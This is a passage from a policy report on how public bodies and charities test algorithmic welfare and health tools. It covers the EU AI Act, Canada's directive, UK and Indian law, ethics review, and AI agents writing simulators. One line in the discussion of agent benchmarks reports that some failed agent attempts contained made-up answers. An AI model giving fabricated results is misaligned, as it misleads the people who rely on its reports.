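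Point 5(a) covers charities only when they act for a public authority. If a city hires a charity to allocate home care, the charity's software is high-risk, but a charity that decides for itself whom to help is outside point 5(a). A European version of SAHELI run by an independent charity would therefore probably not be covered. It is less clear whether a version run by a health ministry would be. The Commission excludes software that only identifies people who need preventive care, provided that nobody uses the output to prioritise or limit access, but SAHELI is designed to prioritise people.

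A child-protection score like Colorado's is also hard to classify, because an investigation is not a benefit that a family applies for, and none of the Commission's examples under point 5(a) includes an investigation. Fixed rules like Robodebt's may also fall outside the Act, which defines AI as a system that "infers" how to produce its output. But the boundary is unclear, because the 2026 amendments list expert systems among the types of AI.

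### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system on the Annex III list can still fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four grounds for this, including that the software performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. Software that translates an application qualifies, and so does a chatbot that tells a caseworker an applicant's age, but not one that answers legal questions about the applicant's claim.

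The Commission would also exempt software that summarises medical reports, provided the caseworker reviews the relevant information. This seems generous, because a summary can leave out a fact that would have changed the decision, and a busy caseworker may not go back to the full report.

Few decision-support systems qualify for the exemption. It never applies to profiling, meaning the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Fraud scoring is one example. The Commission also says that scoring or ranking is more than a narrow procedural task, and that a specific recommendation about a case is more than preparation.

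Providers decide for themselves whether their system is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules. They must document their reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasons. In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency warned, based on interviews with developers, sellers and users, that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes.

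The guidelines may narrow those loopholes, but they are still a draft. The Commission has promised the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Testing against a pass mark set in advance

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the consolidated text of the Act's rule on risk management, requires providers to test high-risk systems. They must test to find the best ways of reducing a system's risks, and to make sure that it performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. They can test at any suitable time during development, but they must do so before selling the system or putting it into service.

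They must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, and a threshold is the value the system must reach. Article 9 doesn't define "probabilistic", but a sensible reading is that the threshold should allow for chance.

Suppose a city builds a tool that flags benefit applications for review. Its caseworkers find an error in 30% of the applications they investigate, and the city wants to be 95% confident that the tool does better. It runs the tool on 2,000 recent applications, and experts review the 300 that the tool flags. The tool passes if they find an error in at least 104 of those 300, a hit rate of about 35%. A tool only as good as the caseworkers would have less than a 5% chance of passing, while one with a true hit rate of 40% would pass about 97% of the time.

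If the city chose the metric after seeing the results, it could pick one that made the system look good. With Smart Check, the choice of measure even changed which group fared worse. A weak system can also pass by chance. If a team checks five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, it has a 23% chance of at least one false pass, and it could report only the best result.

Article 9 lets the provider choose the metric and threshold. It sets no sample size and does not require a comparison with the existing process. The provider also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an assessment by an outside body, so a city that provides its own benefits tool could both choose the test and decide whether the tool passes. Article 9 is still stricter than the current US memo, which does not require a threshold.

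Article 9 does not require providers to use simulation, and the word "simulation" does not appear in it. The Act's definition of real-world testing mentions a "simulated environment", but only to contrast it with real-world conditions. A provider could still use a simulator for part of its testing, for example to forecast how many investigations a tool would generate in a year.

Technical standards could fill in some of the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has commissioned and listed in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, was listed in October. It covers quality management, meaning how an organisation controls its work, and does not set how accurate a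 benefits tool has to be.

Any standard on risk management will matter more for testing, because it could specify how to choose a threshold or how many cases are enough. Outsiders may find it hard to see how standards bodies make those choices. In November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

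### Trying a system on real applicants

Article 60 of the AI Act lets providers test a high-risk system on real cases before they have met all the requirements for launch (*Article 60*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the amended text). The provider must write a plan covering the test's aims, methods, location, participants, length and monitoring, and submit it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The provider must also register the test.

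The test can last six months and can be extended once by up to six more. ARMMAN's seven-week trial would have met this limit, but the Colorado trial took 17 months, which is too long. Amsterdam's pilot manager wanted about 12 more months after a three-month pilot, which would also have exceeded the limit. Small agencies have the most difficulty, because they may see too few clients even in a full year to detect a rise in a rare harm.

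Consent is a bigger obstacle for welfare offices. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the rule that people must give free and informed consent before they take part. The Act relaxes this rule only for law enforcement. Someone who needs benefits to pay the rent may not feel free to refuse the office that provides them, and people with errors in their claims may be the most likely to refuse. Suppose 60% of applicants agreed to take part, and 4% of them had errors in their claims, compared with 10% of those who refused. The test would then find an error rate of 4%, when the true rate among all applicants was 6.4%.

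A pilot that screened every incoming application, as Smart Check's did, would therefore be very hard to run under Article 60. The city could instead meet all the high-risk requirements first and then launch in one district. This launch would not require consent under Article 61, but the city would get evidence from live use only after the system had been formally judged ready. It is unclear whether a shadow run on incoming claims, in which nobody acts on the scores, counts as real-world testing, so a city planning one should ask its authority.

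Providers can also develop and test a system in a regulatory sandbox, for a limited time and under a plan agreed with the authority. The plan can include real-world testing. Every EU country must have access to a sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Processing personal data in a sandbox must not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) calls "particularly challenging". Sandboxes therefore look better suited to retrospective tests, shadow runs and building simulators than to live pilots.

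The amended Act also makes it easier to test for bias. Under the new Article 4a, providers and deployers may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, when no other data, including synthetic data, would reveal the bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the signed version of the amending law, explains that biased eligibility or risk-scoring tools can shut some groups out of public services.

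### What a city that builds its own system has to do

The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider does the testing, writes the technical documentation, runs a quality management system and declares that the AI system complies. The deployer follows the instructions, assigns trained people to oversee the system, monitors it and keeps its logs.

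If a city buys a finished tool from a company, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer. A city that builds a tool for its own use is both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service "for own use" counts as launching it. The same applies if the city pays a contractor to build the tool and runs it under the city's name. Amsterdam would have had both sets of duties for Smart Check.

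The amendments let small firms use a simplified documentation form and parts of a simpler quality management system. A city is not a small firm, so it probably can't use either, even if it has only two data scientists. A charity may be able to use them if it counts as an enterprise under EU rules.

Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must also assess the effect on people's rights before they first use a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment covers how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The organisation using the system must send the results to the market surveillance authority.

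The assessment does not have to include measured error rates. A city could write that single parents "may face a higher risk of wrongful investigation" without finding out how much higher. It could take the figures from the provider's tests, which it would already have if it had built the tool itself. Data protection law may already require deployers to do an assessment, and the amendments also let them reuse relevant parts of it. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* suggests involving representatives of affected groups, but this is optional.

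### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

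According to the amending regulation, the delay is needed because standards, guidance and national authorities are lacking, and without them compliance would cost much more and countries would apply the rules unevenly. This is a good argument for a company that sells the same tool in many countries, since it could pay for one set of tests and then learn that the standard requires another. It is a weaker argument for delaying testing itself, because a city can write down a pass mark before it runs a test without a European standard.

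The main problem with the delay is that systems can run for years without meeting the duties. A city that launches a benefits tool in November 2027 will have more than two and a half years before it must comply. Allegheny County replaced the first version of its child-welfare tool after 27 months, so a system with a similar lifespan could be replaced before it had to meet the Act's testing requirements. Data protection law would still apply throughout.

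The exemption for existing systems also discourages improvements. If a city discovers that an old tool is biased, retraining it might count as a significant design change and make all the duties apply at once. A city short of staff might therefore leave the tool unchanged until 2030. Vendors also have a reason not to change their products, because they can keep supplying identical copies of a product that was on the market before December 2027.

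The delay seems reasonable for the paperwork that depends on standards, but the EU could have kept the earlier date for basic testing, at least for new systems. Article 60 is outside the delayed chapter and already applies, but a city has little reason to use it until December 2027. Until then, the city can put a system straight into service without meeting the high-risk requirements.

### A compliance file for a benefits-screening tool

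Suppose the city with the 2,000-application test plans to launch its tool in January 2028. The tool gives each applicant a score and flags high scores for review. This is profiling for a use covered by point 5(a), so the tool is high-risk and cannot be exempt. The city built the tool and will use it, so it is both provider and deployer. Its file would need roughly the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it would contain here | The city's role |
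|---|---|---|
| Classification | Why the tool is high-risk | Provider |
| Risk analysis | For example, a wrong flag delays rent money, or caseworkers treat a flag as proof | Provider |
| Data record | Where past claims came from, which ones nobody checked, and which groups are under-represented | Provider |
| Test plan, dated before the test | Hit rate above 30% and a gap in wrong flags between groups below 5 percentage points, both with 95% confidence | Provider |
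| Signed and dated test reports | Results overall and by group, including any failures | Provider |
| Decision on remaining risk | Who judged it acceptable, and why | Provider |
| Instructions and oversight | What the score means, its known weaknesses, and who can overrule it | Both |
| Quality management and monitoring plan | Who may change the model, and how the city will track errors after launch | Provider |
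| Declaration of conformity and registration | The city's formal statement that the tool complies, and its entry in the EU database | Provider |
| Rights assessment | The Article 27 assessment and proof that the city notified the authority | Deployer |
| Logs | Records of the tool's operation after launch | Both |
| Real-world test papers, if there was a test | Plan, approval, registration and consent forms | Provider |

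The fairness threshold would probably be the hardest to meet. Suppose the 2,000 applicants fall into two equal groups and the tool wrongly flags about 9% of each. For the city to be 95% confident that one group's rate is less than 5 points above the other's, the gap measured in the test must be no more than about 2.9 points. With only 100 applicants in each group, the tool would fail even if the test showed no gap. The city should therefore work out how many cases it needs before it sets the threshold, especially if it wants to check small groups.

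Reviewing 300 flagged files at two hours each would take 600 hours, or €19,200 at the hourly rate in the Commission's cost study.

The file could be complete even if the tool was worse than the caseworkers. If the city had set the pass mark at a 20% hit rate instead of 30%, the tool could have passed with 73 correct flags out of 300, or about 24%. A reader of the file should look first at how the city chose its thresholds and whether it measured its caseworkers' performance first.

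## What do Canada, the United Kingdom, India and ethics committees require?

Canada, the UK and India do not require simulation before launch either. Canada has the most specific rules of the three, which require federal departments to test automated systems for bias. UK public bodies must meet general equality and data protection duties, while India relies mostly on voluntary AI guidelines. Ethics committees can be stricter than any of these rules because they can block a trial until they see enough evidence that it is safe.

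### Which systems Canada's directive covers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019. The version in force in 2026 dates from 24 June 2025, when the government strengthened the rules on testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover provinces, cities or charities, which provide much of the country's welfare, housing and child protection. It also does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the federal child benefit.

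Within those institutions, the directive covers any system that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes a system that only shows an officer a score or a summary, so departments can't use anything like the US "principal basis" test to avoid the rules. Opening an investigation into someone's conduct also counts as a decision, so the directive would probably have covered Smart Check.

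Fixed rules count too, unless they only do a calculation or apply a clear legal criterion such as a minimum age. Robodebt would probably have been covered, because averaging replaced an officer's judgement about whether someone had under-reported their income. A federal version of SAHELI would be harder to classify, because a phone call with health advice may not affect anyone's legal interests.

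The directive covers live pilots as soon as the output contributes to decisions about real clients, whereas US agencies can exempt a limited pilot. It does not cover tests on sample data, or in a sandbox where nobody acts on the results. A department can therefore run a retrospective test or a simulation study, and probably a shadow run, without first completing the directive's paperwork.

### How a questionnaire produces a level

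Canadian departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final result. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, of which 107 are for the system's data and its impact on people. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures to reduce the risks.

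A project that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risks has its risk score reduced by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level and therefore the department's duties.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Testing and monitoring | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
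| Outside reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Who makes the final decision on a case | The system can | The system can | A person | A person |
| Who must approve the launch | A program official | A program official | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The 15% reduction can change which requirements apply to a project. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is level III. If the department earns 62 points for reducing risks, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The same reduction moves a system with 149 points from level IV to level III, where it needs only one reviewer and no approval from ministers.

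This would be reasonable if the points reflected measured reductions in risk, but most of them don't. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains many questions about procedures, such as whether the department keeps an audit trail, logs overrides and has a documented process for testing its data. A department could do all of this and still have a system that performs badly.

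The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for the questions about reducing risks, because a department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. But on the questions about the risks themselves, a department can get a lower risk score by not knowing the answer. For example, a team that doesn't know how long a wrong decision would affect someone would have to choose "brief", which probably lowers its score.

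In two older assessments of Employment Insurance tools, the tool with the lower score faced the stricter rules. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a workload model at 30 points and level I, so it needed no peer review. It lists a tool for reducing a backlog at 27 points and level II, so at least one expert had to review it. The levels presumably differ because the two assessments used editions of the questionnaire with different maximum scores.

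### What Canadian departments have to test

Testing is required at every level. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments had to develop processes for testing the data and the model for unintended bias and other causes of unfair results. The draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) added accuracy and human rights to the list of things to test for.

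Departments must have a testing process, but they choose the measure, the pass mark and the number of cases. They do not have to compare the system's errors with those of their staff. The questionnaire includes a question about the programme's current performance against its targets, but a target could be as simple as answering applications within 30 days.

Other questions, more useful for finding bias, cover whether the team has checked the system's performance for people of different ages, races, languages and disabilities, whether it found differences, and whether the training data represent the people the programme serves. A team can answer "no" to all of these if it explains why. The department must publish its answers, so outsiders can at least see which checks it skipped.

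The definition of a test environment includes the word "simulators" in both the 2023 text and the draft amendments. The directive does not apply to systems in a test environment, so it mentions simulation only when describing what it excludes.

### Canada's outside reviewers

From impact level II upwards, experts must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends allowing one to three months. Reviewers normally need at least five years' experience. They check the impact level, look at the evidence of bias testing and judge whether the system is ready for real use. At level IV, they must produce at least two independent reports.

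Reviewers work mainly from the department's documents and do not have to reproduce its results, so the review is not an independent test of the system. A good reviewer could notice that a team had tested only on past cases that caseworkers had chosen to investigate, but might miss a coding error that the documents don't reveal. The department picks the reviewers and can pay them, although reviewers must disclose payment as a possible conflict of interest. The department can reject their recommendations if it gives a reason.

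The directive is an internal government instrument, not an act of Parliament. Mabkhout's *Directive* argues that such instruments guide officials' discretion but are not truly legally binding. Someone harmed by an untested system might therefore have to challenge the decision in their own case instead of suing over the missing test.

### What UK law requires

The UK has no general law on how public bodies must test AI, but the public sector equality duty can make some testing necessary. This duty, set out in the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies in Great Britain to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. It also applies to charities when they carry out public functions.

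In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty because the force had never tried to find out, itself or through independent checks, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. A council that buys a benefits-fraud detector would therefore be wise to test it for bias, even if the vendor won't reveal how it works. The ruling did not set a method or a pass mark for such tests.

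Data protection law also requires organisations to assess the risks before they use personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. If an organisation can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, before it starts. The assessment must describe the risks and safeguards, but the law does not require the organisation to support it with measured error rates.

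Decisions made without meaningful human involvement have stronger safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on these decisions, a reform that King & Spalding's *EU & UK AI Round-up* (2025) calls significant. People are entitled to know about such a decision, contest it and have a person intervene. These rights rarely help with decision-support systems, because they don't cover a decision if a caseworker genuinely considers the system's score. They also apply only after the system has made a decision, so they cannot replace testing.

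Central government departments must also publish records of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. This is a requirement of government policy rather than an act of Parliament, and it is voluntary for councils. A record can describe how well a tool performed in tests, which helps outsiders ask questions, but publishing it does not mean that the tests were sound.

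### UK guidance on models and evaluation

The UK government's guidance on analytical quality covers simulation models. *The AQuA Book* (2025) applies to "all forms of analytical evidence". Under *Quality assuring analysis*, the checks apply to anything that could loosely be called a model, including spreadsheets, machine learning and rough calculations. *Government Functional Standard GovS 010 Analysis* classes simulation as one type of analytical model.

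A department that simulates a benefits tool should therefore verify and validate the simulator as well as the tool. This helps protect against a simulator with an invented probability in its code, but the guidance applies only once somebody has decided to build a simulator.

The guidance grew out of a review of government models by Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's top official. The review followed expensive modelling errors in the 2012 competition to run the West Coast rail line. Those errors were in an ordinary financial model that did not use AI.

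The UK government's separate *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* covers whether a system achieves its aims, and advises departments to plan the evaluation as early as possible. Early planning matters because a department that switches every office to a new system on the same day has no comparison group. If it introduced the system in half its offices first, chosen at random, it could measure the effect at little extra cost.

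The guidance supplements the Magenta Book, the government's handbook on evaluation. A 2026 update added an annex on "Test and Learn", which means using research to adapt a programme repeatedly before a full evaluation (UK Civil Service, *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated*, 2026). This approach suits a decision-support system that changes as staff use it. But a team that keeps adjusting the system on the same cases will need new cases for the final evaluation, because reusing the old ones would overstate the system's performance.

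### What applies to an Indian charity

India has no general AI law that requires testing. SAHELI went into use in April 2022, before India had its current data protection law or its national AI guidelines. ARMMAN's team therefore did its early testing without a legal checklist for the system, although health research rules already applied.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 covers charities as well as companies. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and scheduled most duties for May 2027. From then on, an organisation that uses personal data to make a decision about someone must make sure the data are complete, accurate and consistent. This duty applies to the system's inputs, so a prediction about a mother could still be wrong even if her age and income were recorded correctly.

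The Act's closest equivalent to a testing duty applies to organisations that the government designates as "significant", based on factors such as the amount and sensitivity of the data they hold. They must carry out an impact assessment and an audit every year, and check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A charity with millions of health records could conceivably be designated, but most charities probably won't be.

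The Act also exempts research and statistics that meet the government's standards, provided that nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person. A simulation study on old records could qualify, but a live system that decides whom to phone could not. The exemption makes simulation easier, though the Act does not require it.

The Indian Council of Medical Research, the national medical research body, published ethical guidelines on AI in health in 2023. They call for rigorous clinical and field validation before a health system uses AI on patients, though they are not law in themselves. Field validation also involves real people, so a team first needs some evidence from a safer method, such as a retrospective test, a shadow run or a simulation.

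India's technology ministry released the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They cover all sectors and rely on existing laws. They encourage organisations to assess risks, publish information about their systems and give people a way to complain. The guidelines are voluntary, although a funder could require a charity to follow them as a condition of a grant.

Ethics review is the binding requirement for a charity like ARMMAN. India's 2019 rules require institutions that conduct biomedical and health research to have an ethics committee that follows national research guidelines. A randomised trial of whether phone calls lead mothers to take iron pills would need such a committee's approval.

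### When a test counts as research

Ethics committees review research, but managers can usually approve changes to their own service. According to the UK's Health Research Authority, any one of three features suggests that a project is research: it assigns people to groups at random, it changes anyone's care from the accepted standard, or its findings are meant to apply beyond the service.

| Test | Usual treatment |
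|---|---|
| Retrospective test to improve the charity's own system | Service improvement |
| The same test, designed to produce general findings | Research |
| Shadow run to check the software | Usually service improvement |
| Live pilot in one office | Either, depending on its purpose and whether it changes accepted care |
| Randomised trial | Research |

Indian guidelines similarly exempt some low-risk work from ethics review, such as internal quality audits and evaluations that a government agency runs only to improve its own programme, as long as the data don't identify anyone. ARMMAN is not a government agency, and its researchers publish their findings, so it would have been hard to call their work service improvement. The charity's own ethics board approved both the simulation work on past data and the field study.

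An in-house board knows the programme well but may find it awkward to refuse a project that the charity's leaders want. National guidelines reduce this problem by calling for a chair from outside the institution and for outsiders to hold about half the seats.

The distinction between research and service improvement can subject a trial to more scrutiny than a full launch. A charity that switches 20,000 mothers to an untested ranking could call the change service improvement and skip the ethics committee. If it randomly assigned 10,000 of them to the new ranking, it would need approval, even though it would expose half as many people to possible errors and learn far more. There is still a case for reviewing trials, because researchers may ask participants to accept a risk for the benefit of future clients. But the same argument supports some independent review of large launches, which affect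 people just as much.

### Can an ethics committee require simulation?

An ethics committee has to judge whether a study's likely benefits justify its risks, and it can withhold approval until the researchers provide more evidence. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, requires studies on people to rest on adequate earlier work, including laboratory experiments. Under SPIRIT-AI, an international guideline for AI trial protocols, researchers should describe the existing evidence for the system. Neither document generally requires simulation.

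In some projects, though, a request for evidence could amount to a request for simulation. Suppose a committee wants to know whether a new ranking would leave some mothers without a call for six months. If the charity has never used the ranking, past records can't show this directly, and a live test would expose mothers to that risk. A simulation could at least estimate how often this would happen under different assumptions.

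The clearest documented case comes from diabetes research and involves a regulator rather than an ethics committee. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator with 300 virtual patients, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. Researchers could then go straight from simulation to a trial with real patients.

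Even here, simulation was accepted but not required, since developers could still have tested on animals. The simulator also rested on firmer evidence than most in the social sector. Researchers can measure how a person's blood sugar responds to insulin many times a day, but a simulator for a programme like ARMMAN's has to predict the effect of a phone call that most of the mothers have never received.

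It is hard to find a documented case of an ethics committee refusing a social-sector trial until the team had run a simulation. ARMMAN's approvals are not an example. The simulation by Behari and colleagues came out in 2024, three years after the field study by Mate and colleagues, so it can't have been a condition for approving that study.

Committees can also limit harm by asking for a shadow run, a small first stage, or an independent group with the power to stop the trial. A small first stage includes too few people to give much reassurance about rare harms. A committee might reasonably want a small first stage to test the system on real people and a simulation to explore many months of use in advance, since neither can do both.

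| | Who is bound | What test the rules name | Is simulation named? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | About 97 federal institutions | Bias testing before launch, then monitoring | Only in the definition of a test environment | The department, with outside reviewers from level II |
| UK | Public bodies, and charities carrying out public functions, under equality law; all organisations using personal data, under data protection law | No specific test, though the equality duty can require checks for bias | Yes, in guidance, as a type of model that needs checking | Courts and the Information Commissioner; departments check their own models |
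| India | Organisations using personal data, with most duties due from May 2027; institutions doing health research | Checks on algorithmic software for "significant" data holders; clinical and field validation in health guidelines | Not as a requirement | The Data Protection Board for personal data; ethics committees for health research |
| Ethics review | Researchers whose study counts as research | Enough earlier evidence to justify the risk | Not as a general requirement, but a committee can ask for it | The ethics committee |

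## Can the testing be made cheaper without making it weaker?

AI agents can already do much of the programming for a simulation study, which can make that part of testing cheaper without weakening it much, provided that someone checks the code. Using language models to simulate clients is riskier, because comparisons with real people give little reason to trust the models' forecasts of how an intervention changes behaviour. Agencies can also save money without AI, for example by sharing simulators or choosing by lottery which offices get a new system first.

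In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proposed using language-model agents to help design and test decision-support systems. Agents would help with the design by talking to a charity's staff and choosing the states, actions and goals for a model such as a restless bandit. Agents would also play the charity's clients so that researchers could test the system on them. People would stay involved at every stage. The paper contains no experiments, so any evidence that this works must come from other studies.

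### Writing the simulator's code

According to *Unlocking the Potential of Past Research* (2025), researchers at the University of Exeter used generative AI and rebuilt two published healthcare simulations from their descriptions in journal articles, then added user interfaces. They concluded that the work needed their own expertise and repeated testing, so a charity with no modeller could not have counted on the same result.

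AI agents have improved greatly since the Exeter study appeared in March 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and measures the longest tasks that a model can complete half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The core of an ARMMAN simulator, with its weekly loop, cap on calls and a few rival rules, would probably take a skilled person less time than that. But someone would still need to check the agent's work, because agents fail half the time on the longest tasks by this measure.

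Studies of physics and chemistry simulations give larger counts of failures. In *PDE-Agents* (2026), a team of AI agents set up and ran engineering simulations, and 97.8% of 1,369 runs succeeded. The agents got 85.4% of tasks right at the first attempt and most of the others by retrying. Most of the failures came from impossible settings, a lack of computer memory or calculations that broke down. These all stop a run, so they are easy to notice, but a run that finishes can still model the wrong thing.

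*MDGYM* (2026), which tests agents on molecular simulations, reports these less obvious errors. Among GPT 5.5's failed attempts, 43% contained a syntax error, 31% an incorrect simulation and 6% a made-up answer. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 30%, 18% and 1%. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often the agents failed overall. A syntax error usually wastes a few minutes, but an incorrect simulation can produce a believable number that ends up in a report to the charity's board.

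Another problem with social simulations is that outsiders often can't tell what the code does. *ODD+LLM* (2026) describes software called YuLan-OneSim that generated working simulators for fifty social-science scenarios. A language model first described each scenario using ODD, a standard template meant to give another modeller enough detail to rebuild the simulation. The descriptions covered the kinds of people in each simulation and how they interacted, but not how the software assembled the text given to each simulated person or turned the reply into an action. Another modeller would have had to guess those steps.

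Cheap code also makes more checks affordable. A charity could write one full description of its simulator and have two AI agents from different companies build it separately. If the programs gave different results, one of them would have a bug or the description would be ambiguous. Agreement would not prove that the model was right, because both programs would use the same probabilities.

The time an agent saves depends on how much of a study is programming. Suppose a study takes 100 working days, 40 of them spent on code. If an agent writes the code and a person spends 8 days checking it, the study takes 68 days, about a third less. The other 60 days go on work such as deciding what counts as engagement, getting permission to use the records and comparing the model with real data. Agents may shorten some of that work too, but the charity's staff still have to make the decisions.

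### The missing data on how people respond

An agent could write the simulator for the earlier worked example in minutes, but the charity would still need to call real mothers to find out whether a call raises a type A mother's chance of re-engaging to 0.50 or to 0.20.

Because code is cheap, it is easy to run the simulator with every plausible value for type A and see how accurately the charity needs to know the figure. Phoning only type A beats an equal split whenever the figure is above 0.15, the value for type B. If the true figure is 0.50, as few as 20 trial calls could be enough to show that it is above 0.15, because about 10 of the women would re-engage, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.73. If it is 0.20, the charity would need more than 400 calls for an 80% chance of telling it apart from 0.15. But in that case the ranking brings back an average of only one more mother every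 two weeks than an equal split, so the charity loses little if it can't tell the two values apart.

A language model may not be reliable enough to fill the gap from what it has read. Afane, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, tested something similar by asking versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to share out 1,000 lead-testing kits in each of three US cities. The models' accuracy averaged 0.46 and reached 0.66 at best. They often cited old data or gave stories about a neighbourhood more weight than the figures.

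The researchers judged accuracy against their own priority score, so a model could lose marks for weighing need differently. They also used 2025 models. Still, the models often overlooked West Englewood, which has one of the highest rates of raised lead levels in Chicago, and this is hard to justify under any sensible weighting.

### Simulated people against real ones

Researchers can simulate a client by giving a language model a description of the person and the situation, then asking what the person would do. *LLM-based Agent Simulation for Maternal Health Interventions* (Martinson, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used this method for a phone health programme like ARMMAN's. The models predicted whether a mother would listen to health information from an automated message or a live caller. Milind Tambe worked on this simulator and co-wrote the papers on the three earlier ARMMAN simulators.

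The team asked for each prediction several times and used the variation in the answers to measure the models' uncertainty:

Entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers in which the mother listens. Entropy ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to 1, when they split evenly. Combining several models also gave better predictions than using one. Low entropy shows only that a model's answers are consistent. If the model is wrong about women who share a phone with their husbands, it could give the same wrong answer every time.

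The closest check of simulation against a social programme's field results comes from two trials of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated the participants in both trials. The Swedish trial tested a payment of 200 kronor and four other treatments. The trial in rural Ghana tested a health message and two sizes of cash payment. Official records showed who actually got vaccinated.

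The researchers tested GPT-4o and four smaller open models as released. They also trained the open models on eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys, on a pilot sample of a fifth of the trial's participants, or on both. They compared the forecasts with the behaviour of participants whose results were not in the training data. Without pilot data, some forecasts of the vaccination rate were wrong by up to 75 percentage points.

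The forecasts for the Swedish payment show what training on a pilot does.

| Source of the forecast | Effect of the payment on vaccination, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Four models trained on other experiments and surveys | 45, 20, 8 and −5 |
| Four models trained on the pilot alone | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| The pilot's own result, with no language model | 1.6 |
| Actual effect among the remaining participants | 4.7 |

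The models trained on the pilot mostly reproduced its result, including its sampling error. Their typical error across the five Swedish treatments was 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the pilot's own estimates and 2.3 for assuming that no treatment worked. An agency that had already paid for the pilot would have gained nothing from the simulated people.

In the Ghanaian pilot, the larger payment appeared to reduce vaccination by 6.9 points, but among the remaining participants it raised vaccination by 11.2 points. Villages there differed so much that a pilot with only ten or eleven per treatment could easily get the direction of the effect wrong. Training a language model on the pilot villages could not correct for the villages left out of the pilot.

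The models were better at predicting which individuals would get vaccinated, but only in Sweden, where participants had answered questions about their attitudes to vaccines. There, training on the pilot cut the squared prediction error by 15–17% compared with assigning everyone the average rate for their treatment. An ordinary regression using only four of the attitude questions performed equally well. The useful information therefore came from the questionnaire, and a charity that knows only its clients' age, income and schooling should not expect the same result.

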